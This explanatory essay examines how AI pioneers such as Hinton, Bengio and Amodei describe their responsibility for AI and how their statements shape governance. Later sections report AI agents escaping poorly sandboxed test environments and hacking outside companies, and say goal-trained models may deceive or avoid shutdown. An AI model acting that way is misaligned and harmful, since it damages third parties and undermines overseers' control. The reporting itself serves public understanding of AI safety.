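# How AI pioneers describe their responsibility for AI, and how their statements are used in AI governance

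## What responsibility means, and who the AI pioneers are

An AI pioneer is a researcher whose work made today's artificial intelligence (AI) possible. Many have said publicly, most of them since 2023, what they think they owe the world for the technology they helped build. Some express regret and ask governments to act. Some run AI companies and argue that the responsible course is to build AI carefully themselves. Others place responsibility with the people who use AI, and a few have refused to take part in the work. Legislators, journalists and campaigners cite these statements in arguments over AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules for building and using AI.

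The three best-known pioneers are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a deep-learning program until its outputs fit a set of examples. Programmers do not write out its rules in advance, which is one reason why even its makers find its behaviour hard to predict. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

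Several company heads also count as AI pioneers because they began as researchers. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and Dario Amodei did research at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is harder to classify because he came to AI from running and funding start-ups. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning, lists Hassabis and Amodei as signatories under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". Altman's statements still matter to governance because OpenAI builds some of the most capable models.

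The pioneers' statements carry weight partly because of their prizes and partly because the pioneers understand the systems better than most of the officials who regulate them. Their warnings can also seem more credible because they appear to go against their own interests. This is plausible for Hinton, who had left Google, but less clear for the head of an AI company, because a warning about powerful AI also advertises the company's product. Understanding how a network learns does not make someone an expert on who should pay for the harm it causes.

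### Five senses of "responsible"

A pioneer who says "I feel responsible" can mean several things. A hypothetical accident in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) helps to separate them. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing still. She falls and breaks an arm. Suppose that John works at the gym.

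John is *causally responsible* because he helped cause the fall, whether he meant harm or made an honest mistake. The same is true of the electrician who put the button there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from moral responsibility, which concerns whether others can properly hold a person to account for what happened.

*Blame* is moral fault for an outcome, and philosophers usually hold that it requires control and knowledge. If somebody shoved John against the button, he did not act freely and is not to blame. If John took the button for a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him for the broken arm. But ignorance can itself be a fault. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, never asked a colleague to show him round, or walked past a warning sign above the button, most philosophers hold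 that his ignorance does not excuse him, or at least not completely.

They disagree about how much John had to foresee. On a strict view, he must have believed that Mary might break an arm. On a looser view, he only had to believe that somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a good deal for scientists. Hardly anyone working on neural networks in the 1980s could have predicted a particular fraud or weapon forty years later, but it is much easier to predict that people would find harmful uses for a powerful general technique.

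*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to prevent or repair harm from now on. Once Mary is on the floor, John ought to help her, and the owner of the gym ought to label the button or move it, even if the owner had done nothing wrong before then. A pioneer can accept such a duty, for instance to work on safety or to warn the public, without admitting past fault.

*Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an employee, and a "forum", such as a manager. The actor must explain their conduct to the forum, which may ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps punish. Setting up such a relation requires somebody to settle who is accountable,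 for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A newspaper interview settles very little of this. The paper counts journalists among the possible members of a forum, but a reporter, unlike a court, cannot compel a scientist to answer.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The gym may have to pay for Mary's treatment even if nobody there behaved badly, because some laws impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so overlook the aspects of responsibility that do not concern compensation.

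A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. John may have caused the accident without being to blame for it, while the owner, who was not near the button, pays for the damage. So a pioneer who accepts responsibility in one of the five senses does not necessarily accept it in the other four.

People who wrote rules for AI were slow to draw these distinctions. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, including OpenAI's charter and Google's principles. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Sixty of the 84 mentioned responsibility or a related idea, but the review found the terms "rarely defined". Some guidelines made developers responsible, others designers, "institutions" or "industry". The guidelines also differed on whether an AI system could itself be held accountable as a person can. The review itself counted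 responsibility, accountability and liability as a single principle. It predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence only of the early debate.

### The problem of many hands

A large AI system has thousands of contributors, whereas the gym example has only John and one button, so each of the five senses of responsibility is harder to apply. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. In government, many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody together, but Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson recommended asking whether each person helped to cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

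People can be responsible for harm they did not foresee in detail. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies this principle to disasters such as oil spills. An oil executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular safety check. It is enough that the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable, given strong incentives to finish fast. "I had no choice" is rarely a valid excuse either, since it usually means that the speaker disliked all the options.

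Still, after an investigator has given each person their share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm, because a badly built organisation can turn modest failings into a catastrophe. Thompson therefore turns from blame for the past to responsibility for design. An organisation should name particular people in advance to watch over its structure and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers have to be independent and know the organisation well, which is hard to combine because inside knowledge comes from being close to insiders. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) presents the same difficulty, because many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that sell them.

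The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in her 1996 article "Accountability in a Computerized Society", which described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm caused by software. In a paper with Cooper and others about 25 years later, she examined whether the barriers also apply to machine learning.

1. **Many hands.** Companies and not individuals produce software, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault as well. Machine learning lengthens the chain. One group picks the data, another trains the model, and a third firm adapts the finished model to a use that its makers never had in mind.
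2. **"Bugs".** Developers present errors as natural hazards of programming, for which nobody is to blame. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning than for older software, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong.
3. **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which cannot bear blame. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Take a model that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy: its engineers can say of each missed tumour that the system performed exactly as promised, although it was people who decided that 94 per cent was good enough.
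4. **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights in their software while their terms of service disclaim liability for what it does.

The first barrier applies especially to the pioneers. Many other people stand between a scientist who published a training method and a patient with a missed tumour, and most of them knew more than the scientist did about the particular use. The pioneers' causal responsibility is real but remote, which makes blame hard to establish. Blame is easier to establish for those who later took charge of a company, because they also decide what to release and when. Cooper and colleagues think the barriers can be lowered, because people can trace harms through the chain with enough technical effort. They also favour strict liability for some harms that many people contribute to, which would shift the cost from the victims to whoever is best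 placed to prevent the harm.

### Framing, and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The pioneers' influence on governance depends at least as much on how they describe what they did as on what they did. Communication scholars call this framing, and most of them start from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame a matter is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out, in a way that promotes a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and how to remedy it. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged their actions to be atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

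A frame need not perform all four functions, and what it omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes. Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

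The *Statement on AI Risk* is a good test of these ideas because it is only 22 words long. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day it was published, 30 May 2023, including Hinton, Hassabis and Altman. Bengio and Amodei also signed.

The statement clearly identifies the problem as human extinction. It gives the cause as "AI", without naming a company, laboratory, government or scientist. It ranks the danger but assigns no blame. "Mitigating" expresses an aim without specifying a measure, so it could cover an international treaty, a licensing law, a halt to all development or more safety research inside the companies. The statement also does not specify whose priority this should be. In terms of the five senses of responsibility, the signatories affirmed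 a forward-looking responsibility but left open who bears it.

An earlier letter was more specific about who should act and how. In March 2023, as Goudarzi recounts, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders urged AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The head of a leading laboratory who signed that letter would have accepted an obligation to pause this training, while signing the May sentence required no change in the laboratory's work.

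The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. It wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared the concern. In the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, went a little further and called for guardrails, new institutions and global action. But the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement, not the press release.

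So the statement attracted signatories who agreed on little else. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the technology industry, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March letter. *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make a vast effort to prevent it. He wrote to Sullivan that the statement sounds true whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or thinks that catastrophe is the default, and called this "a tent large enough to include me."

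One signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI could wipe out humanity. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and deserves comparable effort. Newspaper headlines focused instead on extinction, and Schneier concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. The list of signatures is good evidence that many prominent scientists wanted governments and the public to take severe risks from AI seriously. It is weak evidence of what each of them believed about extinction, and no evidence that they agreed on who should do what.

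The statement still excluded people who thought it defined the wrong problem. LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, rejected the premise in a column titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, objected to what the statement left out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he pointed to systems already used in policing, courts, job interviews and airports that researchers had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced. He argued that the search for risks that might never exist drew attention away from these systems. Unlike a future extinction, they already have identifiable makers and buyers.

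## Hinton and Bengio: regret, warning and an appeal to governments

Hinton and Bengio both signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which did not specify who should reduce that risk. Both have since said more about their own part in building AI and about what governments should do. Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that the two of them had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other. They differ more in how they judge their own past. Hinton regrets how things have turned out but denies any guilt, while Bengio thinks he was wrong to ignore the dangers for so long.

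### Hinton's two kinds of regret

Hinton resigned as a vice president of Google in May 2023. He explained on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly", as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He was correcting a New York Times article that he thought readers could take to mean he had left in order to criticise Google. He then conceded that he had perhaps overreacted and was "just correcting a nuance", according to the website Truth or Fiction.

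*One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) quotes him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were now very close to it. Fortune (2023) reported that he wished he had a simple solution but was not sure one existed, and that he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic".

Hinton spoke more directly about his own conduct in December 2024, when he went to Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, an interviewer for the prize's website asked what he could have done differently, and he replied that he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. He had always assumed that superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, was a long way off and that researchers could worry about it later. He also recalled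 that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them.

At a press conference the next day, Hinton said he had no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he should not do. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier (CKPG Today, 2024).

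He drew the distinction more fully a year later. On 8 December 2025 the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao asked him whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into a dangerous situation. As Sun (2025) recounts in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, Hinton answered that there are two kinds of regret:

- **Guilty regret** is regret for an act that one knew to be wrong when one did it. Hinton said he has none, because he expected AI to be mainly good, for instance in health care and education, and "wasn't very aware of the risks".
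- **Hindsight regret**, as Sun describes the other kind, is regret about how things turned out. Hinton feels "a bit" of this, because AI is arriving faster than he expected and people may not have enough time to work out how to coexist with it.

Hinton then added a separate defence, about his causal role rather than what he knew. He said that many people developed AI together and that without him the field might have lost "a week or two". In 2023 he had used the phrase "the normal excuse" for the similar idea that somebody else would have done the work.

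His tone darkened in 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Guardian interview of 13 October in which Hinton said that people have only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating. He was also answering Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had dismissed his predictions. Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades. He said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

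On 3 November the Guardian published a second interview, in which Hinton said the sentence that TechRadar used as its headline, *'It might be that we would have been better off never developing it'*. He hedged the statement, spoke of "we" rather than "I", and was judging the result rather than his own decision, even though it sounds like the confession he had declined to make for two years. A person can consistently believe that the world would be better off without AI and that he did nothing wrong given what he knew in the 1980s. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hinton denied being a "doomer" in the same interview. Later that month he told Channel 4 News that people could still do many things to prevent the worst, according to *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

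So Hinton admits that he helped build the technology, that he started worrying about it later than he would have liked, and that it may turn out worse than having no AI at all. He denies that he knew the work was wrong, that he would choose differently with the same knowledge, and that his choice made much difference. In the terms used for the treadmill accident, he accepts a small causal responsibility and rejects blame. He has left unclear whether he *ought* to have known, because wishing he had worried sooner is weaker than admitting he had a duty to.

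### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio does admit a fault of this kind. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, traces his views from the start of his research career in 1986.

Bengio writes that for most of that time his aim was purely scientific. He wanted to find out whether a few simple principles, like those of physics, could explain intelligence. He did not think about dual use, the use of the same knowledge for good or harm, because AI fell far short of human abilities and the work was only academic. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted".

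About ten years before the essay, companies began to use deep learning widely, and Bengio began to think about its effects on society. He concentrated on the benefits, such as drug discovery, and on harms that seemed manageable, such as discrimination. He helped bring about the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. His work on ethics at the time left out the danger he now considers the greatest.

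Bengio also received a clear warning. By the end of 2019 he had read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI system more capable than people could pursue aims its makers never intended. Bengio understood the argument but did not change course. He still believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would gain a great deal from AI long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems that did not yet exist. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe, and that it never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands.

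ChatGPT changed this. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Bengio had been working for more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

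As he read more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that researchers, "myself included until now", were racing to build such agents anyway. He told TIME that this was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

Bengio's account of himself is more damaging than Hinton's. Hinton says he was not very aware of the risks, while Bengio says he read about them in detail, understood the reasoning and carried on with his work. His explanation is that people want to see themselves as good, so they dismiss thoughts that would make their work look harmful. This is plausible, but it cannot show who is right about AI, because people who warn of catastrophe also have reputations and identities to protect. Bengio concedes this, and writes that biases probably still affect his own thinking.

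### How a qualified statement becomes a confession

The essay opens by disputing a headline the BBC published on 31 May 2023, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. Bengio writes that he never made that statement to the BBC or any other outlet. By his account, he said that the situation is emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who, like him, had built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society.

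The BBC article quotes the beginning of that remark and then a sentence that the essay leaves out: "You could say I feel lost." Bengio goes on to say that one has to keep going, engage, discuss and encourage others to think. If the quotation is accurate, he did use the word "lost". But "over life's work" is the BBC's wording, which its reporter took from a paraphrase saying that his life's work was no longer clear to him. Bengio is right that the quotations do not contain the headline's claim, but his denial is broader than the evidence supports.

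Other outlets went further with the same interview, in which Bengio said "you could say I feel lost". Pringle's article in Fortune, published the same day, had a headline saying that Bengio "says he has regrets over his life's work", although none of the quotations in the article contains the word "regret". Futurism then published Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*.

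Something similar had happened to Hinton four weeks earlier. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that "part of him" regrets his life's work. The headline of *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) drops that qualification and presents him as regretting his life's work. By the end of the month, the BBC reported in its article about Bengio that Hinton had retired saying he regretted his work.

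These few headlines cannot show how often journalists do this, but each rewriting, in Entman's terms, strengthens the moral judgement and weakens the remedy. In the BBC interview, Bengio had asked for companies building powerful AI to be registered, for governments to track and audit them as they do makers of aeroplanes and medicines, and for people who work closely with such systems to be certified and receive ethical training. The headlines reported that he felt bad but left out these proposals. Editors do not always drop the qualification; TechRadar's headline of November 2026, for example, kept Hinton's "it might be".

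### LawZero and a more hopeful Bengio

Bengio had told TIME that he would shift his own research towards safety, and that cutting the probability of disaster to a tenth would be worth doing even if nobody could cut it to zero. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer kinds of AI. Its funders include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

LawZero's main idea is what Bengio calls "Scientist AI". Companies train their leading models to achieve goals, such as completing a task or pleasing a user. This training may lead a system to deceive people or avoid shutdown when doing so helps it succeed. Bengio wants to train a model only to make honest predictions about the world, with probabilities attached, and to give it no goals of its own. Such a model would have no goal to advance by flattering or misleading anyone. Scientists could use it for research,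 and engineers could use it to check more autonomous systems or as a base for building them.

By January 2026 this work had raised Bengio's optimism "by a big margin", according to *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and did not know how to solve the problem. Now he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, and expected it to take a reasonable number of years. Bengio is judging a project he founded, and he acknowledges that few others who study catastrophic risk share his confidence. LawZero must also succeed before companies' autonomous agents become dangerous.

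Bengio was more hopeful, but he still asked at least as much of governments. He told Goldman that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. To guard against this, LawZero appointed a board to help it decide whom to work with and how to share results. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The board's power to restrain LawZero does not extend to companies that build AI differently.

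### Two frames compared

Entman's four functions of a frame make it easier to see where the two men differ.

| Function | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People may lose control of AI that is smarter than they are, and attackers can misuse it in the meantime | People may lose control of highly autonomous AI, and attackers or governments may misuse it |
| Cause | AI has advanced faster than expected, with too little work on safety | Companies compete to build autonomous agents, and researchers avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image |
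| Moral judgement | Regret about the outcome, without guilt | He was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore dual use |
| Remedy | Slow down, and put far more effort into learning to live with superintelligent AI | Develop AI without goals of its own, and have governments oversee the companies |

Hinton and Bengio see nearly the same problem, but their different explanations support different moral judgements. Hinton attributes it to a speed of progress that hardly anyone expected, so researchers need not be guilty of anything. Bengio's explanation, that researchers looked away, implies that they did something wrong, although he softens the charge by treating it as a common human weakness.

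Bengio's explanation also gives him a reason to distrust the companies without calling their leaders wicked. He told Goldman that many people at the major AI laboratories share his concerns, but that competition pushes them to build ever more powerful systems and to believe that their own organisations are beneficial. He calls this "motivated cognition" and says that he experienced his own research in the same way. His own case supports the argument that good intentions are a poor safeguard inside a company whose income depends on carrying on, because he read Russell's book, understood it and still carried on at a university, without a company's revenue at stake.

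Hinton makes a similar demand with a shorter argument, that AI is coming too fast and so somebody must slow it down. Both men treat their present duty as more important than the past. Bengio compared AI with climate change when he spoke to the BBC, saying it would be better if people had not put so much carbon into the atmosphere, but the question is what they can do now. This is forward-looking responsibility, and both men pass the largest share of it to governments by appealing to them to act.

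### Three appeals, from October 2025 to October 2026

Three joint texts show what the appeal amounts to. Bengio signed all of them and Hinton signed two.

In October 2025 both men signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It is far more specific than the 2023 extinction statement, because it names a measure and sets conditions for ending it, but it does not name anyone who should impose the prohibition. Only states can do so in law, so governments are the natural audience. The text leaves open which governments should act, what kind of law or treaty they should use, and who would decide whether the conditions are met.

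The looser wording attracted a wide range of people. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the actor Stephen Fry and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The number of signatures grew from about 1,500 early on to more than 71,000 by July 2026. Bengio added a demand beside his signature that the public have a much stronger say. Hinton, who had thought a pause unrealistic in 2023, now supported a ban on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since the ban would allow other AI research to continue, but he had clearly become more willing to ask for limits.

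On 27 March 2026, Bengio, Russell and 14 others signed the second text, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Hinton is not among the signatories. The Elders are a group of former heads of state and other public figures, founded by Nelson Mandela. The signatories call on governments worldwide to "manage" AI and identify three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. They want an inclusive global dialogue, with an essential role for the United Nations.

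Most of the declaration concerns harms that have already begun, such as mass surveillance, discrimination and the strain data centres put on electricity and water. It does not mention superintelligence. This partly answers Sharkey's objection to the 2023 statement, that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice. The signatories accept that "AI is here to stay", but they reject three common arguments against government intervention: that technology moves too fast for governments, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They propose no particular law, however, so a government could claim to be "managing" AI while changing very little.

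The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 is narrower and much more practical. About 400 researchers from 34 countries, with Hinton and Bengio among them, addressed it to several parties at once. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they asked the following:

- **Organisations that develop or test AI models capable of cyberattacks** should adopt strict containment standards immediately. They should isolate such models from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight.
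- **Governments** should meanwhile work towards a more formal system of oversight.
- **A new international body** should set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public.

The researchers were responding to a series of AI hacking incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta and Google reported incidents of their own, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). The letter attributes such incidents to "insufficiently sandboxed environments", meaning test systems that did not properly isolate the models from the outside world. For the short term, it recommends "airgapping" the models, or disconnecting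 them from the internet.

A month before the letter, six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which had no formal means of enforcement. The researchers replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk, though someone who believes that could still want a common containment standard.

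In the year between the first text and the last, the demands became more specific but addressed a smaller danger. A ban on superintelligence would address what Hinton and Bengio fear most, but nobody has said how to run it. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has disconnected a model from the internet, but airgapping does not solve the problem of how people could control a system much more intelligent than themselves. The personal admissions are also gone, and neither the 2025 statement nor The Elders' declaration mentions what its signatories did in the past.

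### The case for warning, and for asking states to act

The position rests on two claims. The first is that people who understand a technology owe others a warning. When the Nobel interviewer asked what responsibilities scientists have, Hinton replied that scientists understand AI much better than politicians or the public do, although they still disagree among themselves. Someone who sees a danger that others cannot should warn them whether or not he caused it, so Hinton has this duty even if he is right that he has nothing to feel guilty about.

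A warning does not require certainty either. Bengio recalls a 1939 dispute between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio suggests that a scientist reporting results should behave like Fermi, but someone deciding what to do about a possible catastrophe should behave like Szilard. Hinton makes the same point with his remark about the bus. However, the argument depends on the figure of 10 per cent, for which neither Hinton nor Bengio has statistics, and Bengio admits that nobody has past experience from which to calculate one.

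The second claim is that only states can bind every company. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers, money and staff to its rivals, and the danger arises anyway, so even leaders who want to be careful may find it irrational to stop. A law solves that problem within a country because it applies equally to all competitors, and an international standard could do the same between countries. The hacking incidents of 2026 strengthen this argument. Four of the largest AI developers, including companies with strong reputations for safety, had containment failures within months of one another, which makes it hard to blame one careless firm.

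The first claim is the stronger of the two, since expertise in neural networks does not extend to designing institutions. States can also bind companies but may not choose to. Four days before the containment letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Hinton himself predicted at the Nobel press conference that there would be no regulation of autonomous weapons, because governments are "unwilling to regulate themselves", as CKPG Today reported.

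He has nonetheless continued to appeal to governments. In September 2026 he briefed US senators (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*) and signed a letter calling for more independent oversight of AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). But by November he expected many leaders to take notice only after a disaster. He told the Guardian that an AI-driven attack on energy systems could cause a huge power failure, perhaps before the end of 2027, and temporarily bring down the world's financial system. He thought people could recover from it and that it might finally persuade "world leaders other than Trump" to act.

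## Company leaders: building AI in order to make it safer

Hinton and Bengio want governments to restrain the companies that build AI. Some leaders of those companies say they fear much the same dangers, but conclude that careful people should build the technology themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has explained this reasoning most fully, in two essays from September and November 2026.

### Amodei's argument

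Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. As Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he soon saw that AI would also bring serious risks, which left him with the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". His answer, there and in the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

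1. Somebody will build powerful AI. If careful people refuse, they give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.
2. The risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it.
3. A careful developer can raise standards at other companies.
4. It can do this more effectively if it is among the leaders.
5. So people who take the risks seriously should build AI, and build it carefully.

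Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. But Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and its commitments make stopping expensive. Kennedy reported in November 2026 that the company had just sold shares to the public, had yet to make a net profit and had promised to spend $1 trillion on infrastructure.

### Would somebody else build it?

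The prediction that somebody will build powerful AI is partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe it start companies such as Anthropic. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models. If they are right, Anthropic, though founded to make AI safer, also helped to bring the danger closer.

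Amodei could reply that this is in the past. Several organisations can now build powerful AI, and the others would carry on if Anthropic closed. That is a fair reason for Anthropic to stay in business, but a weaker reason for having started it. Fear of authoritarian states explains why Amodei wants a democratic country to be ahead, but not why American companies have to race one another. He accepts much of this, and now wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit how fast AI advances.

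### Do the builders' choices matter enough?

Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong.

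This last claim is much stronger than necessary for the argument, and much harder to support. Choices can matter a lot and still leave a large risk. Bengio's worry that nobody knows how to control an AI agent still applies, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, though less severe.

He answers that researchers can now study the problem directly. Current models act as agents and sometimes cheat or deceive, so they offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger. This opportunity is a good reason to expect progress, but nobody has yet shown that it would be enough.

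### The race to the top

Amodei plans to influence other companies by showing that responsible practices are possible and letting the market spread them. He calls this the "race to the top" and stresses that it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

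Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few do, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the press.

The obvious weakness is that this is an executive's account of his own company's influence. The race to the top is also weakest for the precautions that would hurt a company most, because a rival will copy a practice only if doing so hurts it less than losing recruits would. That may well be true of publishing a safety report, but it is much less likely to be true of delaying a profitable model for six months.

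In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military access to its AI, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, so the market rewarded Anthropic's refusal, but not enough to keep OpenAI, its closest rival, from taking the work.

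More encouragingly, Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Altman called the commitment "a great idea" in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He also agreed on the need for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI's capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

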